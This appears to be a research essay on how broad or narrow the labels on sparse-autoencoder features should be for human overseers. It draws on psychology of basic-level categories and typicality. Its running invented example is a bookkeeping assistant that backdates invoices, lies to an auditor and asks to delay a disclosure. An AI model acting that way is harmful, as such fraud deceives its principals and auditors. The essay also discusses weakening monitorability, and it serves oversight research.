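# How general or specific should the labels on a model's features be for human overseers?

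## Feature labels and the levels at which they can be written

Interpretability researchers break the activity inside an AI model into thousands or millions of units called features, and label each one with a short description in ordinary words. Overseers read these labels to judge whether the model is safe or behaving wrongly. Labels can be broad or narrow. If a feature becomes active when a bookkeeping assistant handles invoices with false dates, its label might be "dishonesty", "accounting fraud" or "backdated supplier invoices", and an overseer will expect something different from each.

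Overseers can also read what a model writes, including its reasoning before it acts, but that evidence is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving system are declining. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves more of the evidence inside the model.

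### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recomputes at each layer. The individual numbers are often hard to interpret. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers, so it represents each concept as a direction, a pattern across many of the numbers, and these patterns overlap.

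A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train to pull these patterns apart. If x is the list of activations for one token, the SAE computes

x̂ = W_dec · ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_dec

The inner part is the encoder. It multiplies x by a table of learned weights (W_enc), adds a learned offset (b_enc), and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is a list, much longer than x, of every feature's activation strength on this token. A zero means the feature is inactive. The outer part is the decoder. It multiplies each active feature's direction, stored in W_dec, by the feature's activation strength and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x.

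The network is trained to make x̂ close to x while activating few features, and these two aims conflict. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe Anthropic's version, which adds a penalty on the activation strengths to the squared error of the reconstruction. This penalty constrains the network in place of a traditional autoencoder's narrow middle layer, since the middle layer here is wider than the input. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) say in *DECODE* that typically under 1% of features are active on any one input, which is at most about 160 in a dictionary of 16,384.

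Ideally, each feature then stands for one concept. Kim and colleagues give the example of one feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". Most readers would describe the first as mathematics and the second as misspelling. But the training objective contains only reconstruction and sparsity. It doesn't refer to human concepts or a preferred level of generality, and the features vary in how general they are. Ronge and colleagues point to features that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 for the Golden Gate Bridge, transit infrastructure and sycophantic praise.

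Some researchers doubt that an SAE is necessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of its neurons, the network's own units, have one main job when positive and negative activations count separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though they note that few current tools work with neurons. The outcome of this dispute has limited bearing on labelling, because neurons also need descriptions and also differ in breadth. In image models that Cammarata trained at different sizes, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars.

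### Why overseers depend on labels

Kim and colleagues say a typical SAE dictionary has 16,384 to 262,144 features, and the largest one in Templeton and colleagues' work had about 34 million. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 270 hours to look through the smallest of these dictionaries and about 280 working years to look through the largest. Earlier studies therefore checked small samples by hand, usually around a hundred features.

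Even a single suspicious conversation can leave an overseer with many feature activations to examine. An SAE reads one token at a time, so the number of activations grows with the length of the text. If 100 features are active on each of 500 tokens, there are 50,000 activations to examine. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) puts the number at thousands to millions for even short transcripts. Many of the features involved, which the team calls "boring", track syntax or the particular words the model used to express a decision, and have no bearing on safety.

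Language models write most of the labels that people read. In automated labelling, a language model receives a feature's top-activating examples, the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and proposes a description of what they have in common. Often another model then uses this description to predict which other passages activate the feature. The label's detection score measures how accurate those predictions are.

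Ronge and colleagues stress that a label written this way is based entirely on what activates the feature and is initially independent of how the feature affects the model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap show how much a neuron's activating inputs and its effect can differ, using an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron adds the word "John" to the model's output, both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. "John" does not appear in the automated description of when the neuron activates, so an overseer who read only that description would have no reason to connect the neuron with the name.

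### Three levels of generality

The vocabulary for broad and narrow labels comes from psychology. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, define a category as a set of objects that people treat as equivalent, and a taxonomy as a system that relates categories by class inclusion. Every category except the highest lies entirely within one broader category, which also contains other things. Furniture, for example, includes all chairs but also tables. The more a category includes, the higher its level of abstraction.

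Rosch and colleagues distinguish three levels of category. The basic level (chair, car) contains the most inclusive categories whose members still have many attributes in common. Members of the broader, superordinate categories (furniture, vehicle) share only a few. Members of the narrower, subordinate categories (kitchen chair, sports car) share many attributes, but they share most of these with neighbouring categories too. A kitchen chair, for example, is like any other chair in most respects.

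Labels for a feature can also range from specific to general, as in this invented example. A company gives a bookkeeping assistant, built on a language model, access to its ledger, incoming invoices and email. Researchers train an SAE on the assistant's activations and find a feature whose top-activating examples include a bill that arrived in January but is dated December, so that the cost falls in the previous year; a message asking a supplier to reissue an invoice with an earlier date; and a draft reply in which the assistant agrees to record the false date.

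| Level | Furniture | Tools | The bookkeeping feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superordinate | furniture | tool | dishonesty |
| Basic, or middle | chair | hammer | accounting fraud |
| Subordinate | kitchen chair | claw hammer | backdated supplier invoices |

Backdating an invoice to misstate the accounts is a kind of accounting fraud, which also includes invented sales and hidden debts. Accounting fraud is in turn a kind of dishonesty, which also includes flattery and made-up citations. But a bookkeeper may backdate an invoice for an innocent reason, such as replacing a lost original. The phrase "backdated supplier invoices" describes a document and omits the intent to deceive, which both broader labels include. From here on, the phrase refers only to fraudulent backdating.

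The fit with Rosch and colleagues' scheme is also looser than the table suggests. They chose nine taxonomies of concrete objects for their tidiness. Five judges had to agree unanimously on a single superordinate for each basic object, and the researchers dropped any superordinate, such as food, that cut across many other taxonomies. Categories of wrongdoing are much less tidy. One person would file a backdated invoice under accounting fraud, another under forgery or tax evasion, and "dishonesty" cuts across almost every kind of human activity. "Accounting fraud" is the middle term of this particular ladder, but experiments on furniture and fruit cannot show on their own whether people treat it as they treat "chair".

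### The range of the feature and the range of the label

Both features and labels can be general or specific, and a feature's generality is easy to confuse with its label's. A feature is general if a wide range of inputs activates it, while a label is general if a reader takes it to cover a wide range of cases. The feature's range depends on the model and the SAE, so rewording the label does not change it. The label's range depends on who wrote it and which examples they saw.

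Suppose the bookkeeping feature activates only on backdated supplier invoices but is labeled "dishonesty". The overseer examines a conversation in which the assistant lied to an auditor about missing receipts, and the feature is inactive throughout. Relying on the label, the overseer wrongly concludes that nothing inside the model corresponded to dishonesty and moves on. The label alone caused this error, because the feature behaved as it always does.

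A label can also be narrower than its feature. For example, a feature might activate on all kinds of deception but be labelled "backdated supplier invoices" because its strongest examples all happened to involve invoices. An overseer worried about lies to auditors would skip it in the list. If they later see it active in a conversation that contains no invoices, they will probably conclude that the feature is noisy, even though it has detected the behaviour they are worried about.

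Even a label of the right breadth can mislead, because a feature may not exactly match the concept its label names. One concept may be spread over several narrower features (feature splitting), or a general feature may stay inactive on some cases it should cover because a narrower feature activates instead (feature absorption). Ronge and colleagues add that nothing in an SAE limits how similar two features may be, so a dictionary can contain features that each make sense individually but that no one can clearly tell apart.

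Kim and colleagues' diagnostic system, DECODE, similarly separates failures of the SAE from failures of the label writer. The SAE is at fault when a feature activates on examples with no coherent pattern, or when two features split one concept arbitrarily. The label writer is at fault when the examples share a pattern but the description omits it. One such failure is "missed context", where the description leaves out a topic, domain or tone that all the examples share. The label "dates on documents" would fail in this way for the bookkeeping feature. A single low score for a label cannot distinguish these cases, which need different remedies. Rewording the label won't repair an incoherent feature, but it can fix a poor description without retraining the SAE.

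Researchers can also change how broad the features themselves are. Anthropic tried averaging a model's activations over a whole turn of conversation and training an SAE on the averages. In one test, a model had to name the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and it wrongly answered 95. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic. The most active feature of the turn-averaged SAE concerned incorrect answers in number puzzles, which is closer to what an overseer would want to know. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. But when it had to use the features to pick out one turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones. These results are preliminary, and Anthropic asks readers to treat them like remarks at a lab meeting.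 They also concern features rather than labels.

### The overseer's three jobs

Overseers use labels for finding suspicious features, for confirming what a feature does, and for deciding how to respond.

Finding means choosing, from thousands of features, the few that deserve a closer look. At this point the overseer relies mostly on the labels, having not yet opened the examples behind them. Kim and colleagues observe that Neuronpedia, a website with a page of evidence for each feature, lets users search the labels but offers little guidance on which features to inspect. Anthropic usually starts with a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly and looks for important features among those active in it, which still leaves a long list of labels to read.

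To confirm a label, the overseer takes one feature at a time, treats its label as a hypothesis and tries to disprove it. Ronge and colleagues adopt two conditions as a working standard: the feature must activate reliably when the concept is present in the input, and manipulating the feature must change the corresponding concept in the output. For the bookkeeping feature, testing the first condition requires cases that fit some of the three labels but not others, such as an innocently redated invoice, an invented sale and a lie that has nothing to do with money. Testing the second requires steering, in which researchers set a feature's strength by hand and observe what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues set the "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum and asked the model for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. Its answer changed from "Walk" to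 "Walk across the bridge". The effect was much more specific than the label, though one answer is weak evidence.

The company's response depends on how broad the confirmed finding is. If the feature covers accounting fraud in general, the company might use it to monitor the assistant's other conversations, a use of features that Anthropic also describes. If it covers only backdated supplier invoices, such monitoring would miss invented sales, and checking the December ledger may be more useful. The overseer also has to know whether the feature responds specifically to committing fraud or to fraud as a topic. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond both to code with security vulnerabilities and to abstract discussion of them. A fraud feature that worked this way would be as active when the assistant explained to a new employee why falsifying dates is forbidden as when it falsified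 a date itself.

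## Why people favour the middle level of a taxonomy

People shown a picture of a kitchen chair nearly always call it a "chair", rather than the more general "furniture" or the more precise "kitchen chair". If people favour the middle level for wrongdoing too, an overseer should find "accounting fraud" easier to use than "dishonesty" or "backdated supplier invoices". Whether they do depends on why they prefer "chair".

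### What people know at each level

Rosch and colleagues gave 200 students the names of objects from their nine taxonomies and asked them to list every attribute they could think of. Each student saw names from only one level, and 20 students responded to each name. The researchers counted an attribute if at least six of the 20 listed it. In this selection from their results, the basic and subordinate figures are averages across the categories at each level.

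| Taxonomy | Superordinate | Basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 3 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Vehicle | 4 | 8.7 | 11.2 |
| Clothing | 3 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Fruit | 7 | 12.3 | 13.7 |
| Fish | 6 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Bird | 11 | 14.7 | 15.3 |

The basic level stands out because the number of attributes rises most sharply there, although the subordinate names have the highest total in every row. Going from furniture to chairs, tables and lamps adds 6.0 attributes, and going on to kitchen chairs and desk lamps adds only 1.3. The difference is smaller for vehicles, where the two steps add 4.7 and 2.5. Seven other students then checked the lists, and only unanimous corrections were accepted. After these corrections, furniture had no common attributes, its basic categories averaged 7.0, and "kitchen chair" had no more than "chair".

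The last two rows surprised the researchers. Anthropologists who studied folk names for plants had found that people naturally group them at the level of oak and maple, so the team had classed trout, eagle and maple as basic categories and fish, bird and tree as superordinates. But the students knew 11 attributes of birds in general, and cardinals, eagles and sparrows added only 3.7 more. For these students, tree, fish and bird were basic categories, like chair. Rosch and colleagues thought this was probably because the students lived in cities and did not know what distinguishes one kind of tree or fish from another. The basic level therefore depends partly on what the reader knows, and experts can have a more specific one.

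The same step appears in how people use objects. Another 200 students described the muscle movements they make when using each object, and the researchers counted a movement when at least four of 20 people put it at the same point in the same sequence. Furniture as a whole had 1 such movement, basic categories such as chair averaged 11.7, and subordinates such as kitchen chair averaged 12.3. People sit down on a kitchen chair much as they sit down on any other chair, but they use different kinds of furniture in different ways.

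When students named pictures freely, 1,595 of the 1,618 names they wrote were basic. Some students had a packet containing two kinds of chair, two kinds of table and so on. They still wrote "chair" and "table", though only subordinate names would have distinguished the pictures. Most of them could have used other names. In a separate check, students made no mistakes with the superordinate names and few with the subordinate ones, except for some trees and the fish.

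Students also verified basic names the fastest. They heard a name, saw a picture half a second later and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. For correct names they took 535 milliseconds on average at the basic level, 591 at the superordinate level and 659 at the subordinate level. This suggests that the basic category comes to mind first, although an overseer who spends minutes on a feature will not notice a difference of 56 milliseconds.

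Another experiment used a task closer to searching. Students had a fifth of a second to decide which side of a card held a picture of an object, seen through a patterned mask. They were right 81% of the time with no name beforehand, 90% after hearing the object's basic name, and 88% after hearing its subordinate name. The superordinate name did not help, because a word like "furniture" gives no particular shape to look for. Accuracy after it was 69%, which did not differ reliably from accuracy with no name.

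### From cue validity to category utility

Rosch and colleagues' explanation is that attributes come in clusters. Things with feathers usually have wings, and things that look like chairs can usually be sat on. They argue that basic categories are the broadest ones that still follow these clusters. They measured this with cue validity, P(C|f), the probability that a thing with attribute f belongs to category C. Wings, for example, are a good cue for "bird". A category's score is the sum of its attributes' cue validities.

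Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, repeat Murphy's 1982 objection to measuring a category by P(C|f), the probability that a thing belongs to the category given that it has a certain feature. Every bird is an animal, so a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird, and the broadest category always scores highest. The reverse probability, P(f|C), tends to favour the narrowest category, since a robin, for example, is more likely to fly than a bird in general.

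Corter and Gluck start instead from what categories are for, which in their view is predicting the attributes of things. Suppose someone has to guess whether a newspaper has a picture on its front page, and 60% of newspapers do. Experiments on guessing show that people tend to say "yes" about as often as the thing happens. They will therefore say "yes" and be right in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases. If they learn that the newspaper is a tabloid, and 90% of tabloids have such a picture, this rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Category utility is the size of this gain, summed over all attributes and multiplied by how common the category is:

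CU(C) = P(C) × Σ [P(f|C)² − P(f)²]

If a third of newspapers are tabloids, the front-page picture contributes 0.33 × (0.81 − 0.36) = 0.15. Black ink contributes nothing because every newspaper uses it, not only tabloids.

A small invented taxonomy shows how the levels compare. It has two superordinate categories, each containing two basic categories, each containing two subordinate ones. The eight subordinate categories are equally common. Each superordinate or subordinate category has one attribute of its own, and each basic category has three, which makes 22 in all. An object has exactly the attributes of the categories it belongs to.

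Take one of the basic categories, which covers a quarter of all objects. Knowing that an object belongs to it changes the guesses as follows:

- The attribute of its superordinate category, which half of all objects have, becomes certain: 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.
- Its own three attributes, which a quarter of objects have, become certain: 3 × (1 − 0.0625) = 2.81.
- The attributes of its two subordinate categories rise from a probability of 1/8 to 1/2: 2 × (0.25 − 0.0156) = 0.47.
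- The other 16 attributes drop to zero, which removes the correct "yes" guesses they used to produce: −0.91.

The sum is 3.125, and a quarter of that is 0.78, the score for the middle level. This is the highest of the three, since the same calculation gives 0.69 for a superordinate category and 0.45 for a subordinate one. Counting correct "no" guesses as well would double all three scores and keep their order the same, so the ranking doesn't depend on subtracting for learning that an attribute is absent, which may seem odd.

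The subtraction affects the result. Corter and Gluck describe their sum as covering the attributes that members of the category possess, but their published scores for fruit can be reproduced only if the sum also includes attributes that members lack. Without those attributes, the broadest level of the invented taxonomy scores highest, at 1.03, compared with 1.01 for the middle level and 0.57 for the narrowest.

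Cue validity depends on a similar choice. If the sum covers every attribute found anywhere in the category, the broadest, middle and narrowest levels score 11, 5.5 and 2.75, so the broadest scores highest, as Murphy objected. If it covers only attributes that all members share, which is closer to what Rosch and colleagues intended, the scores are 1, 3.5 and 2.75, and the middle level scores highest.

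### Why the middle wins, and when it loses

The middle level scores highest in this example because most of the attributes are at that level. Each row of the next table shows how much the three scores rise when every category at one level gains one attribute of its own.

| Level that gains an attribute | Superordinate score | Basic score | Subordinate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superordinate | +0.250 | +0.125 | +0.063 |
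| Basic | +0.125 | +0.188 | +0.094 |
| Subordinate | +0.063 | +0.094 | +0.109 |

An attribute raises the score of its own level more than those of the other levels. Each object in the example has five attributes, three of which come from its basic category. If every level had one attribute, the scores would be 0.44, 0.41 and 0.27, with the broadest level highest.

Experiments with invented categories support this reading. Corter and Gluck describe a 1983 study in which Hoffmann and Ziessler taught people three hierarchies of eight simple drawings. The level that behaved as basic was the top, the middle or the bottom one, depending on where the distinguishing shapes and symbols lay. That level had the highest category utility each time, though in one hierarchy it tied with another level. A label such as "accounting fraud" therefore doesn't become the natural choice merely because there is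 one term above it and one below.

Category utility is less accurate for ranking the levels that people don't favour. In a 1982 experiment by Murphy and Smith with pictures of made-up tools, people took 678 milliseconds to verify the middle-level names, 723 for the narrow ones and 879 for the broad ones. The middle level has the highest category utility, at 0.47, but the other two are almost equal, at 0.30 and 0.31.

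The score also depends on which other categories a thing could belong to. Corter and Gluck tested real attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. They first assumed that everything belonged to the superordinate category being tested, so learning that something was fruit gave no information, and the basic category scored highest in all nine comparisons. When they added an imaginary contrasting category, the basic level scored highest in only five. Likewise, an overseer who already knows that a list contains only dishonest behaviour would learn nothing from the label "dishonesty", though the same label could be useful in a list where most features concern grammar.

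So far every attribute has counted equally, but Corter and Gluck acknowledge that some matter more than others and say that weights would be easy to add. For an overseer, the intent to deceive may matter more than anything else about a case, and all dishonest acts share it. If the superordinate attributes in the invented taxonomy count double, the broadest level scores highest, at 0.94, followed by the middle level at 0.91 and the narrowest at 0.52. The narrowest level would score highest only if the subordinate attributes counted more than 22 times as much as the others.

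This lopsidedness comes from P(C), the factor for how common a category is. The factor makes sense for everyday vocabulary, because a word that rarely applies is seldom useful. But an overseer who has already opened a feature is asking about the case at hand, however rare it is. Without P(C), and again with equal weights, the scores are 1.38, 3.13 and 3.63, so the narrowest name is the most informative.

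### Specific and distinctive

Murphy and Brownell gave a simpler account in 1985. *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations* (Macé, Joubert and colleagues, 2009) summarises it as saying that seeing an object activates its categories at all levels at once, and that people recognise the basic one fastest because it best combines being informative with being distinctive. "Chair" is informative, or specific, because it implies legs, a seat and a back, and it is distinctive because tables and lamps lack most of these. "Furniture" is too vague to be informative, and "kitchen chair" is not distinctive. The account also explains why people recognise a penguin as a penguin faster than as a bird, since penguins are so unlike other birds.

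Overseers can therefore judge a label by how much they can infer from it and how well it separates the feature from its neighbours. "Accounting fraud" does well on the first criterion, since it implies falsified records, money and someone who is misled. It also does well on the second if only one feature in the dictionary concerns falsified accounts, but if ten do, overseers need narrower labels to tell them apart.

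### When people spot the animal before the bird

Macé and colleagues found conditions in which people recognise the broader category first. They showed people photographs of natural scenes for 26 milliseconds each and asked them to lift a finger from a button if they saw a target. In some blocks the target was any animal, and in others it was a bird or a dog. People took about 40 milliseconds longer to identify a bird as a bird than as an animal, and about 65 milliseconds longer to identify a dog as a dog. The fastest correct responses were also slower when the target was a bird or a dog. The researchers conclude that the visual system forms a coarse impression, sufficient to recognise an animal, before it has the detail needed to recognise a dog.

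In the second experiment, people were slower to recognise a dog than to detect an animal only when they had to reject other animals, such as foxes and bears. In the first experiment, half of the pictures without a target showed other animals, and these caused 90% to 95% of the false alarms. The team then varied that share while people looked for dogs. When all the other pictures showed animals, people took 478 milliseconds on average to recognise a dog. They took 459 when half did and 391 when none did, about the same as the 395 they took to detect any animal.

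Every wrong name in Rosch and colleagues' verification test came from a different superordinate category, such as "apple" for a picture of a chair. People never had to tell apart similar things, like a dog and a fox, so this did not make the basic level harder. Macé and colleagues suggest that the results also differ because earlier experiments made people match pictures to words. The words "dog" and "bird" may come to mind faster than "animal" even if the visual impression comes later. Overseers work with words and have plenty of time, so their situation is closer to Rosch and colleagues' test than to a picture flashed for 26 milliseconds. But similar alternatives probably make the task harder for overseers too, because accounting fraud is harder to tell from an honest bookkeeping error than from a recipe.

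### An explanation without attribute lists

Rosch and colleagues, Corter and Gluck, and Murphy and Brownell all base their explanations on lists of each category's attributes. In *A Linguistic–Sensorimotor Model of the Basic‐Level Advantage in Category Verification*, Wingfield, van Hoef and Connell (2024) object that people can list only what they can put into words, and that an attribute such as "large" means different things for a cup and a piano. They built a computer model without attribute lists or a taxonomy.

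One part of the model is a network of 40,000 words, linked by how often they occur near each other in film and television subtitles. The other part holds nearly 40,000 concepts, arranged by how strongly people say they experience each one through six senses and five parts of the body. To test whether a Labrador is a dog, the researchers activate the word "dog" and let the activation spread to nearby words and concepts. They then activate "Labrador". If the activation of "Labrador" passes a threshold, the model's answer is yes.

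The researchers scored how well the model separated members of a category from non-members, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It scored 0.80 with basic names and 0.63 with superordinate ones. They had tuned its settings on those items, so they repeated the test on new ones, and the scores were 0.91 and 0.83. Human participants in the second test showed an advantage for basic names of about the same size. Wingfield and colleagues conclude that the basic level has no special place in the mind, and that "dog" has the advantage because it overlaps more with "Labrador" than "animal" does, in language and in experience. They left out subordinate names because the model would have had to match "Labrador" with itself, so the result does not explain why "dog" has an advantage over "Labrador".

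The researchers also ran each part of the model alone. On the second set of items, the word network scored 0.86 with basic names and 0.78 with superordinate ones. The sensory part scored 0.71 and 0.72, so it showed no advantage for basic names, although it had shown one on the first set. Patterns in language alone can therefore favour the basic level. Fraud has no characteristic shape or muscle movements, but people talk about it, and a basic level for fraud could arise from how they talk about it. The tests only used objects, though, so this remains a guess.

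### Whether actions and intentions have a basic level

Rosch and colleagues limit their claims to concrete objects, whereas overseers mostly want to know what a model is doing and why. The researchers note that the movements people make with a chair are part of what it is for, but the movements of a hand on a piece of paper are not what makes the paper a cheque. Shape and movement helped to identify the basic level for furniture but don't help with things like cheques. Rosch and colleagues do think their general principle, that people form the categories that differ most from one another, may apply more widely, for instance to how people divide experience into events.

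Zhuang and Lingnau (2021) tested part of this idea in *The characterization of actions at the superordinate, basic and subordinate level*. They built a taxonomy from German verbs, with three superordinate actions (locomotion, ingestion and cleaning), six basic ones, such as drinking and swimming, and twelve subordinate ones, such as drinking water and swimming front crawl. Separate groups of 20 people listed attributes for each level, and an attribute again counted if at least six of the 20 gave it.

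Zhuang and Lingnau ranked all 21 actions by how many attributes people agreed on, giving higher ranks to actions with more attributes. The average rank was 7.00 for superordinate actions, 18.17 for basic ones and 8.42 for subordinate ones, and the basic level ranked reliably higher than both others. Subordinate actions had the fewest attributes that belonged to them alone, as expected if they are informative but not distinctive. They also had fewer attributes overall than basic actions, whereas Rosch and colleagues found that subordinate objects had more than basic ones. The researchers say they are unsure why.

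This is good evidence that everyday physical actions have a basic level, although it rests on only three superordinate categories. It is much weaker evidence about deception. The researchers dropped verbs that are hard to photograph, such as learning and teaching, because they planned to test next whether hearing an action's name helps people recognise it in a photograph. They had also meant to include communication, but telling a joke and telling a story proved much more abstract than the other actions, and people hardly saw listening to the radio as communication at all. That left only one basic action, so the researchers removed the whole category. Lying to an auditor, flattering a user and agreeing to record a false date are all acts of communication. To find out whether they have a basic level, someone would have to collect attribute lists for terms such as "dishonesty", "accounting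 fraud" and "backdated supplier invoices" and see at which level the number of attributes rises most.

Such lists might also miss a difference between actions and objects. Zhuang and Lingnau point out that most research on actions arranges them by goals and means rather than by kinds. Eating a piece of cake may involve picking up a fork, but picking up a fork is not a kind of eating. The bookkeeping assistant's behaviour can be arranged either way. Backdating an invoice is a kind of accounting fraud, and it is also a means of moving a cost into the previous year, perhaps to make this year's profit look better. The label "backdating invoices to inflate this year's profit" includes the purpose, which "backdated supplier invoices" leaves out, but it covers fewer cases. An overseer who wants to know why the assistant acted may therefore need a label that names a higher-level goal but is no broader.

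## Typical and atypical cases: what a label leads its reader to expect

Typicality is psychologists' term for how good an example of its category people judge something to be. People judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance, although both are equally birds in a taxonomy. A category's name brings its more typical members to mind first, so an overseer who reads "accounting fraud" beside a feature will picture one sort of fraud and may not recognise the others.

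### Good and poor examples

Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, asked 209 students to rate 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories on a scale from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor example or not a member). The students agreed closely. When Rosch split them at random into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher, where 1 is perfect agreement. For nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the best example a 1.

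Uyeda and Mandler (1980), in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, collected new ratings on the same scale, with 50 students rating each category. Their averages correlated with Rosch's at 0.92 for furniture and 0.71 for birds. Here are some of them:

| Category | Best example | An intermediate example | Worst example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | chair, 1.24 | lamp, 2.98 | picture, 5.32 |
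| Bird | dove, 2.04 | owl, 3.40 | vulture, 4.74 |
| Vehicle | car, 1.12 | airplane, 3.26 | skates, 5.90 |
| Weapon | pistol, 1.40 | club, 3.24 | automobile, 6.18 |

The last row matters most for oversight. A car is a poor example of a weapon, but it can be just as deadly as a pistol. Typicality measures how well a case fits people's idea of the category, so an overseer who looks only for good examples of fraud could miss serious cases.

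Rosch and Mervis found in 1975 that typical members of a category share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with neighbouring categories. By that standard, a forged ledger entry is probably a typical case of accounting fraud. Like many other frauds, it involves a false record, money and a victim, and it has little in common with honest office work. A polite email asking a colleague to delay a disclosure can also be part of a fraud, but it looks much like ordinary office email.

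People often disagree about borderline members of a category. In *Natural categories*, 30 students decided whether various things belonged to particular categories. On intermediate cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions. Rosch argues in *Principles of Categorization* that this rarely causes trouble because people can think of a category in terms of its clear cases, just as two neighbours usually know whose land they are standing on without marking the exact boundary. Unclear boundaries are a bigger problem for overseers, because a model's misbehaviour may well fall near one.

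### What a category name does to the reader

People judge whether a statement such as "a robin is a bird" is true faster when the member is typical of the category. They also tend to name typical members first when asked to list a category. Rosch's review gives the example of a sentence about twenty or so birds that perch on the telephone wires and twitter in the morning. "Sparrows" can replace "birds" in that sentence, but "turkeys" makes it ridiculous, because someone who read the original sentence had already pictured something small.

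A name can even slow people down. In an earlier experiment by Rosch, people judged whether two colours were the same. Learning the colour's name beforehand made them faster when the two were identical good examples, such as two clear reds, and slower when they were identical poor ones. The effect occurred even when the name came only a fifth of a second before the colours. It vanished when the name and the colours appeared together, so the name must have created an expectation before the colours appeared.

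Rosch found a very similar effect for categories such as furniture when people judged whether two things belonged to the same category, but not when they judged only whether the two were physically identical. Deciding whether an activation fits a label is closer to the first task. The delays are tiny, but the expectation a label creates may matter, since an overseer normally reads the label before seeing any evidence.

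### Generalising from a typical case

People also generalise more readily from typical cases. Rips (1975), in *Inductive judgments about natural categories*, ran three experiments with 404 students. The students learned that one species had an unknown disease and estimated what proportion of the animals in other species had it too. Their estimates were higher when the first species was typical of its category, and also when the two species were similar. Rips proposed that people who know little about a property assume it is distributed like the properties they do know. A typical mammal shares many known properties with other mammals, so people expect it to share the disease too.

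If that is right, people should generalize more readily from mice to bats than from bats to mice, because mice are the more typical mammals. The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker. When Osherson and colleagues asked people in 1990 to choose between two such arguments, the answers split evenly. A reliable preference appeared only when the pair was mixed with others and people were told that one argument is always at least slightly stronger.

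Even a modest tendency of this kind could mislead an overseer who is confirming a label. The obvious way to test "accounting fraud" is to write a blatant forgery and see whether the feature activates. If it does, the overseer will tend to believe that the feature covers fraud in general. Generalizing this way is often reasonable for animals, because mammals have a lot in common, but the overseer has no such assurance about the fraud feature. It may activate only on forged ledgers, so the overseer would learn more by testing some atypical cases too.

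### When the narrow name comes first

People usually identify a thing at the basic level first, as a bird for example, but a penguin is so distinctive that they recognise it as a penguin before they recognise it as a bird. Murphy and Brownell reported this kind of reversal for atypical members in 1985. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, give the example of a racing car, which people recognise as a racing car before a car. They take the reversal as evidence that people do not always identify a thing at the basic level first.

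A feature can be distinctive in the same way. Suppose a feature activates only on emails that politely ask to delay a disclosure. "Accounting fraud" may be a correct label for it, but an overseer who opens the examples expecting forged ledgers will have to work out what the emails have to do with fraud. If the label is "Polite requests to delay a disclosure", the overseer can see immediately that the examples match. So a narrow label may be better for an unusual feature, even in a dictionary where middle-level labels work best for most features.

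This holds only if the feature is confined to the unusual case. If it activates on every kind of fraud, including the emails, the narrow label would hide most of what it does. The narrow label must also distinguish the feature from similar ones. "Polite requests to delay a disclosure" would not do that in a dictionary with ten features for delayed disclosures.

### How a correct label can hide an activation

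Now suppose the bookkeeping feature does cover accounting fraud broadly. Its activation strength might reach 40 on forged ledger entries but only 6 on an email in which the assistant politely asks a colleague whether a note about a disputed loan could wait until the auditors have left.

The labelling model receives the strongest examples, which are all ledger entries, and writes "accounting fraud", which happens to be right. The overseer reads the label and pictures a typical fraud, which is also a forged ledger. Later, the overseer notices in a transcript that the feature is faintly active on the email. The email is friendly and contains no false figures or altered documents. Because it looks so unlike the fraud the overseer pictured, the overseer takes the activation for noise and moves on without asking why the auditors should not see the note.

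The label was accurate and of the right breadth, but the selected examples and the reader's expectation both leaned towards the typical case. They can lean towards different cases, because the labelling model is given the examples that activate the feature most strongly, while the reader imagines what people consider a good example of the words in the label. If the strongest examples had all been backdated invoices, the overseer would still have pictured a forged ledger, because the picture came from the label.

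Activation strength does sometimes follow human judgement. Ronge and colleagues tested a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" in the open model Llama 3.1. They wrote sentences with four increasing degrees of relatedness to coffee: quantum physics, people chatting in bistros, someone ordering a macchiato, and a cappuccino in a busy coffeehouse. The feature's average and maximum activation both rose at each step. For a feature like this, a weak activation indicates a marginal case of the concept in the label. It can still matter to an overseer, because an email that is only marginally about fraud may be the most important one in the transcript.

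### When the rest of the range is something else

For other features, the strongest examples and the remaining ones have different things in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem in 2021, before sparse autoencoders became popular, as an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an earlier language model. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly seemed to share one simple concept, but when the researchers used a different collection of texts, the same neuron seemed to represent a different concept. Any one collection contains only a narrow selection of possible sentences, so its top examples can look more uniform than the full range of sentences that activate the neuron.

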